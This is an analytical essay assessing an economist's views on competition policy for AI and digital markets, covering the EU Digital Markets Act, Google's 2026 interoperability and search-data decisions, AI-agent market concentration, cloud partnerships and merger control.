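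The developers of open models can also restrict them. His precedent was Android, which Google publishes as open software. To preinstall some of Google's main apps, phone makers had to agree not to sell modified versions of Android that Google had not approved. The Commission ruled against Google in 2018, and Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reports that the company lost its final appeal in July 2026. The precedent therefore stands, but its application to open models may be limited. Phone makers could hardly do without Google's apps, whereas a developer who wants to use an open model but dislikes its licence can often choose another.

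His warning about public rules is harder to assess, because he did not say how much risk a government should accept for the sake of competition. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, compromises by exempting developers of open models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses what the act calls systemic risk.

### Partnerships with cloud companies

In the December 2023 paper, Carugati examined deals between AI developers and cloud companies. The developer gets money and computing power, and the cloud company gets a large customer and a model to offer its other customers. He worried most about exclusive deals. Microsoft had invested more than $11 billion in OpenAI and was the only cloud company to host its models, while Anthropic had agreements with both Amazon and Google. Carugati also pointed out that a temporary chip shortage could do lasting damage. If the largest cloud companies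 get chips first, AI developers will go to them and may stay after the shortage ends.

EU merger law covers a partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI only if one firm gains lasting control of the other, while German law requires only a material influence on competition. Germany's competition authority found in November 2023 that Microsoft had this influence over OpenAI, although the deal fell outside the thresholds for review. Carugati suggested that the EU adopt the German definition, but he doubted the change would be worthwhile, since the Commission would have to examine many harmless deals in every industry to catch a few harmful ones. He was right that EU law left a gap. In 2024 the Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, so it could not review the partnership as a merger. OpenAI has since stopped relying on one cloud company, however, and in November 2025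 it agreed to buy computing power from Amazon.

His advice on timing was less consistent. In December 2023 he urged the Commission to act quickly against imminent risks by using interim measures, temporary orders an authority can issue before it finishes a case. Weeks later, in early 2024, he told authorities to resist calls for quick intervention. He said they should first study chips and cloud computing, cooperate with each other and with data protection and copyright regulators, and use their formal powers only when the evidence justified it. The two positions are compatible if authorities keep interim measures for emergencies, but he did not say what would count as an emergency.

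### Google's AI services and the 2026 decisions

Carugati called the move from search engines to answer engines inevitable, even though Alphabet's chairman had said an answer cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. He expected the two to coexist, since someone who just wants to reach Booking.com does not need a generated reply. The forecast has held up well. *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising*, a 2025 Bruegel working paper, finds that AI answers are eroding the dominance of search engines.

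He had also expected the DMA to limit leveraging in AI. Under the act, the owner of a designated operating system must let other companies' services work with it free of charge, and the owner of a designated search engine must share search data with competitors. On 27 January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must meet both duties. The Android part covers 11 features that matter for AI services, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. For example, a rival assistant should be able to send an email through the user's preferred app or order food, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026).

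The Commission made both sets of measures binding on 16 July 2026. *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says that rival AI services should have the same access to Android features as Google's Gemini. Google must also share anonymised search data, and chatbots with a search function are eligible to receive it, according to SCL's *European Commission provides binding guidance to Google under DSA*. The data include what people searched for, which results they saw and what they clicked on.

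These decisions support Carugati's view of where the problems would arise and which rules would apply. They do not prove that Google harmed competition, because, as PPC Land points out, these proceedings do not assess whether a company has broken the law and carry no fine. They also do little for companies like Microsoft's index customers, because a record of searches and clicks cannot replace an index.

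Experts also disagree about how much the data will help. Carugati argued that answer engines improve as more people use them, which would give the leader a growing advantage. Bruegel's *What should be done about Google's quasi-monopoly in search?* argues instead that chatbots learn from web pages and do not depend on user feedback. It adds that search data may still be useful, because people need relevant pages to check a chatbot's replies.

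The measures will take time to have an effect. Google must provide the data from January 2027 and complete the Android changes that summer, and it may first screen recipients for security and privacy risks, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has challenged both orders at the EU's General Court on privacy and security grounds.

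### The French opinion on AI agents

In July 2026 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published *AI agents*, an opinion on systems that can plan and carry out tasks for a user. Its findings are a good test of Carugati's claim about entry. The authority found that the market has many developers and is easier to enter than training a model. Yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84 percent of the market.

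Both facts can be true because a developer who has built an agent still has to find users for it. The authority names this as a major obstacle to growth, along with access to data, the cost of running the models and the difficulty of connecting to other services. Carugati recognized part of this problem in 2023, writing that a model needs products such as search engines and office software to reach people. But he treated this mainly as a way for dominant firms to abuse their position, and he based his conclusion that barriers were low on the cost of building a product.

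His argument fits better with who leads the market. The leaders include OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not own a large search engine or operating system in 2023, so the established platforms have not simply taken over, as some people feared at the time. The authority nevertheless warns that the risks are greater when a company builds an agent into services it already owns. It recommends close monitoring, open technical standards and full use of the existing rules, much as Carugati did in 2024.

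## What is Digital Competition, and what has he argued there?

Carugati founded Digital Competition around the time he left Bruegel in December 2023, though his public profiles give no exact date. A 2024 article places the firm in Nice and CEPA places it in Brussels, so it has probably moved.

Digital Competition mainly sells advice but also does some of the work of a think tank, which is probably why descriptions of it differ. *Digital Competition's Submission to the Commission Public Consultation* (Carugati, 2025) lists its services as research, strategic advice, regulatory intelligence, training, conferences and "think tank initiatives". Its customers are businesses, law firms and government agencies. It also publishes openly, including short comments on new laws and a tracker of competition authorities' studies of generative AI. Carugati, who leads the firm, set out his views most broadly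 in the Digital Competition Outlook of August 2025 and the submission, which he published that September, on the Commission's review of the DMA.

On the last page of the submission, Carugati states that he received no funding for it and that it reflects only his own views, not those of his clients, "which include Amazon". He names no other client and does not say what he does for Amazon or when that work began. Amazon has a direct interest in several of the questions he discusses, such as whether the DMA should cover cloud computing.

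### The 2025 Outlook

The Outlook is mostly a guide to decisions that authorities were about to take, written for people who had to prepare for them. According to PPC Land, Carugati was concerned that large platforms might deny rival AI agents the data or users they need. He also worried that an agent might itself become dominant and exploit its position, or that several agents might keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, much like the pricing software in his thesis.

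His second priority was the spread of laws like the DMA. Britain's competition authority had begun three investigations into whether to regulate Apple and Google under a new regime, and had published roadmaps of measures it might impose. Australia was considering a system that would recognise compliance with other countries' rules, so that a platform would not have to satisfy each regulator separately.

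On mergers, he expected authorities to look more closely at partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and at deals in which a large company buys an AI start-up mainly to hire its staff. Authorities had not yet found any of these harmful.

The last priority was Europe's competitiveness. Only 18 percent of European firms reported using AI in 2025, while the EU's target for 2030 is 75 percent. Carugati blamed part of Europe's weakness on member states enforcing the same EU rules differently, which raises costs for companies operating across borders. He also thought that uncertainty about the use of personal and copyrighted data was slowing AI developers. He had raised a similar concern in feedback he submitted for the Center for Data Innovation in 2021.

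### The submission to the DMA review

The DMA requires the Commission to review the act every three years. For his contribution to the first review, Carugati used public documents, academic work and five confidential interviews, with two national competition authorities, two third parties with an interest in the act and one gatekeeper. All five had answered a public call. Five volunteers are too few to show what regulators or businesses generally think, and readers cannot check what they told him. He did not assess whether any gatekeeper had complied with the law.

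He found that the Commission had designated gatekeepers on time and had listened to firms that contested their status. He counts eight gatekeepers in his text but lists seven in his annex: the six from September 2023 and Booking. Seven is correct, and the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied its review of the act in April 2026, gives the same number, as does the Outlook. PPC Land reached eight in its summary of the submission by adding X, which the Commission had investigated and decided not to designate.

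The mistake does not affect Carugati's main complaint that none of the gatekeepers is European. Six belong to American groups and one is Chinese. He argued that the act may distort competition if it binds these companies but not similar European and Chinese ones. He wanted the Commission to consider investigating the others, after which it can designate a firm even if it is below the size thresholds. In support, he quoted the president of Belgium's competition authority, who had said that national platforms can resemble gatekeepers in their market power and in how they treat business users.

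Carugati did not name a European company that the Commission should investigate. The only European company on his 2022 list of likely gatekeepers was SAP, which sells mainly to businesses. A platform that is powerful in only one country may also be a poor fit for the Digital Markets Act, which covers the whole EU market, and a national authority could deal with it instead. The Commission answers the charge of discrimination by saying that the act applies regardless of a company's nationality.

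Enforcement was slower than Carugati had expected. Three cases that he dates to March 2024 in his annex were still open in July 2025, two against Alphabet and one about Apple's terms for app developers. He described 12 months as a legal deadline, although the act only requires the Commission to try to decide within that time. The Commission took almost 28 months to issue the July 2026 fine in the Google self-preferencing case. He suggested that tension with the United States might have held the Commission back, but he had no direct evidence.

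He wanted the Commission to publish timetables with milestones for the process, as the British authority does. His 2023 model for dialogue had set no deadlines. He also advised the Commission to open formal investigations only when dialogue had clearly failed. The Google case shows the difficulty with this advice, because hotels and airlines feared that changes to Google's results would send their traffic to travel comparison sites, and several workshops had not produced a solution. A timetable cannot reconcile conflicting interests, so the Commission eventually has to choose between them.

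His request for guidance was stronger. By July 2025 the Commission had issued no formal guidance on any of the act's duties, and one of the third parties wanted to know what the rules on moving data between services required. Carugati proposed that the Commission first ask companies where they most needed guidance and then consult them on a draft.

He also wanted the Commission to compare the benefits and drawbacks of each duty and to consider removing those with little effect. The drawbacks he listed included Apple's delay in releasing its AI features in Europe and the loss of a convenient link from Google Search to Google Maps. But he objected to asking gatekeepers how many companies used the opportunities that the act created, because the act does not require anyone to use them. He was right that low use does not prove a breach. However, the Commission would need these figures to decide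 whether a duty's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and gatekeepers are often the only ones who have them.

### National authorities

Carugati found that the Commission and national authorities had mostly cooperated well. For example, Germany's competition authority coordinated with the Commission when requiring Google to ask for consent before combining data from services the DMA did not cover. One authority told him it wanted to help enforce the DMA but had no power to do so under national law.

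He nevertheless recommended that national authorities stay out of matters the DMA already covers. He also asked the Commission to consider preventing them from imposing further duties on gatekeepers under national law. This was a considerable change from 2022, when he wanted the Commission to delegate some cases resembling DMA cases to these authorities.

His reason was that different national rules would divide the EU market, a concern that Amazon had raised publicly in June 2025. At the time, the German authority was using a national law for large platforms to investigate how Amazon controls prices on its marketplace. Academics had made the argument too, so it does not depend on Amazon. But a national authority can sometimes act on a problem that the Commission has no time for or that the DMA does not cover.

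### Should gatekeepers have to notify every merger?

Gatekeepers must report their digital acquisitions, but a report does not necessarily lead to a review. Carugati counts 25 reported deals between September 2023 and July 2025 in his text but lists 28 in his annex. Only one, Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, went through an EU merger review, and that review had begun before the duty to report applied. The European Commission had received 55 reports by the end of 2025. It waits at least four months before publishing them, so Carugati's count from the public list was probably too low.

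Mariniello (2025) wants much stricter merger control in *Reinforcing EU merger control against the risks of acquisitions by big tech*. He calculates that today's gatekeepers have bought nearly 700 small companies since 2000 and that the Commission received merger notifications for only 19 of their attempted acquisitions. He would let the Commission examine every acquisition by a gatekeeper and require the buyer to prove that the deal is harmless. He reasons that authorities are bad at predicting new markets, while the buyer knows the market and its own plans.

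When France's competition authority proposed a duty to notify acquisitions in early 2025, Carugati considered it unnecessary and disproportionate because most acquisitions by gatekeepers had not raised substantive competition problems. This is weak evidence, since the Commission had reviewed less than 2 percent of the deals he counted for Bruegel in 2022.

A better argument for his position is that only 136 of the 1,149 acquired companies in those data, about 12 percent, were likely to be active in a core platform service. Many of the others made software tools and similar things that the buyer could add to its own products. Authorities that reviewed every deal would therefore probably spend much of their time on harmless ones. But the same data include the deals that worry Mariniello. Alphabet bought YouTube in 2006 and came to dominate video sharing, and Meta spent years buying virtual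 reality companies before any authority looked at one of the purchases.

Checking every deal also looks manageable for the Commission. Fifty-five reports in 28 months is about two a month, and the Commission already handles several hundred merger notifications a year. Reviews would burden the buyers and start-ups more than the Commission, because a review suspends the deal and may discourage investors who hope to sell to a large company.

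It is harder to decide who should bear the burden of proof, because even internal documents may not reveal why a buyer shut down a product, as Carugati's example of Beluga showed. The buyer would lose such a case under Mariniello's rule and win it under the present one. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether blocking a harmless deal does more damage than allowing a harmful one. Mariniello has the better case for at least examining the deals, but his evidence does not show that a gatekeeper should have to prove each one harmless.

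Carugati preferred to find out first why countries had not referred more deals to the Commission. National authorities would explain their reasons, and the Commission would publish them beside each deal. This would show which deals the authorities thought harmless and which they had no power to review.

### Call-in powers and the French reform

A call-in power lets an authority review a merger that falls below the normal thresholds. In 2024 Italy used one to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an AI software company, to the Commission. The Commission approved the deal, but Nvidia went to court to challenge the Commission's right to review it. Carugati cited the case as an example of the legal uncertainty these powers create, since companies cannot know in advance whether an authority will intervene.

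The French authority consulted on three options in early 2025. It could gain a call-in power, require certain companies such as gatekeepers to notify all their deals, or apply the law on anticompetitive conduct to completed mergers. Digital Merger Watch, a network of civil society and research groups, supported the call-in power as the most effective option.

Eight days after Carugati published his criticism of the notification duty, Amazon called the duty "disproportionate and discriminatory" in its *Reply to the Public Consultation from the French Competition Authority* (2025). Amazon also opposed the call-in power and preferred the third option. Carugati criticised the uncertainty that call-in powers cause, but in his submission he did not ask France to abandon the idea.

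In April 2025 the Autorité de la concurrence dropped the notification duty and continued to work on a call-in power. Its *Mergers below the control thresholds* describes the aim as effective control with enough legal certainty for companies. Carugati had wanted the notification duty dropped, but many others had also criticised it.

France has since used the third option. Its competition authority fined the medical booking company Doctolib €4.7 million for abuses that included buying a main competitor, according to A&O Shearman's *French Competition Authority, for the first time, sanctions below-threshold deal*. A fine years after the 2018 purchase may deter other buyers, but it does little to bring the competitor back. A law of May 2026 also raised France's normal notification thresholds from 1 September, according to Global Law Experts, so more deals will escape ordinary review, which strengthens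 the case for a call-in power.

### Should the DMA cover AI agents?

In *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, a report for CERRE, Bostoen and Krämer (2025) distinguish two risks. In the near term, the owner of an operating system or another service that agents need may hold back rival agents to protect its own. Later, an agent may become a gatekeeper and steer customers unfairly. For example, if people ask an agent to book a hotel in Rome and accept its first suggestion, hotels would depend on the agent for customers, and its owner could charge them for a recommendation.

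They consider the DMA the best candidate to deal with these risks. Carugati cited their report when he noted that the act's list of core platform services might not fully cover agents. Other specialists also expect agents to become powerful. ICLE observes that people increasingly use AI assistants to reach other companies' goods and content without leaving the conversation.

Carugati advised the Commission to wait before extending the DMA to generative AI. The act is meant for firms whose position is entrenched or soon will be, and he thought generative AI was still competitive. He feared that extending the act too early would distort competition. If the Commission did add a new category, he wanted clear evidence that the market was likely to become entrenched, and a definition covering only the services most at risk.

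The existing act already addresses part of the near-term risk by requiring Google to open Android features to rival AI services. But it does not cover every case, and the Commission turned to competition law when Meta barred AI providers from communicating with users through WhatsApp.

Waiting is riskier if an agent itself becomes a gatekeeper, because adding a new category requires new legislation. The Commission may take 18 months to investigate whether a new category is needed, the DMA took almost two years to go from proposal to law, and a newly designated firm has six months to comply. The whole process could take about four years. ChatGPT had been out for slightly less time than that when the Autorité de la concurrence found, in a July 2026 opinion, that three companies were far ahead in AI agents. Their lead suggests that Carugati's evidence could arrive too late to be much use, although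 the lead may still shrink quickly and so does not prove that the market is entrenched. The Commission might save time by designating an agent as a virtual assistant, a category already on the list.

### The Commission's 2026 review

Many of the respondents who advised the European Commission on AI wanted it to enforce the existing rules strictly, and many others wanted new ones. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, urged caution because the market was young and competitive. Carugati's advice was closest to this group's, though he also wanted the Commission to check whether the existing duties still suited AI.

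The Commission did not add generative AI as a core platform service in its April 2026 review. It called AI a maturing technology but said it deserved "special vigilance" because parts of the industry have the economies of scale and network effects found in other digital markets. The decision matches Carugati's advice, but many others gave the same advice, so the match is not evidence that he influenced the outcome. The Commission was also more worried than he was. It had already opened the proceedings on Google's Android and search data, and it was monitoring whether the AI summaries in Google Search complied with the act.

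It also saw no need to change the form on which gatekeepers report their acquisitions, as Carugati had recommended. The reports had been useful for following the market, since the vast majority of the acquisitions in 2025 concerned AI.

The Commission was less patient than Carugati on cloud computing. No cloud provider had met the DMA's thresholds for users. Some respondents blamed the act's definitions, which are hard to apply to a cloud service. For example, an office worker may use a program without knowing that it runs on Microsoft's computers, and it is unclear whether Microsoft should count that person as a user of its cloud.

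Carugati wanted the Commission to consider first whether competition law and the EU's Data Act could solve the problems. The Data Act makes it easier for customers to change cloud provider and limits what a provider may charge them for moving their data. It also applies to every provider, whereas the DMA would bind only the largest. But the Data Act mainly covers switching and helps less when a company bundles its cloud service with other products.

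On 18 November 2025, ten weeks after his submission, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should fall under the DMA despite missing the thresholds. It aimed to finish both within 12 months. A third investigation, with a report due within 18 months, is closer to what Carugati had asked for. It examines whether the act's duties can deal with bundling, unbalanced contracts and the difficulty of connecting cloud services, or whether the Commission should propose changes.
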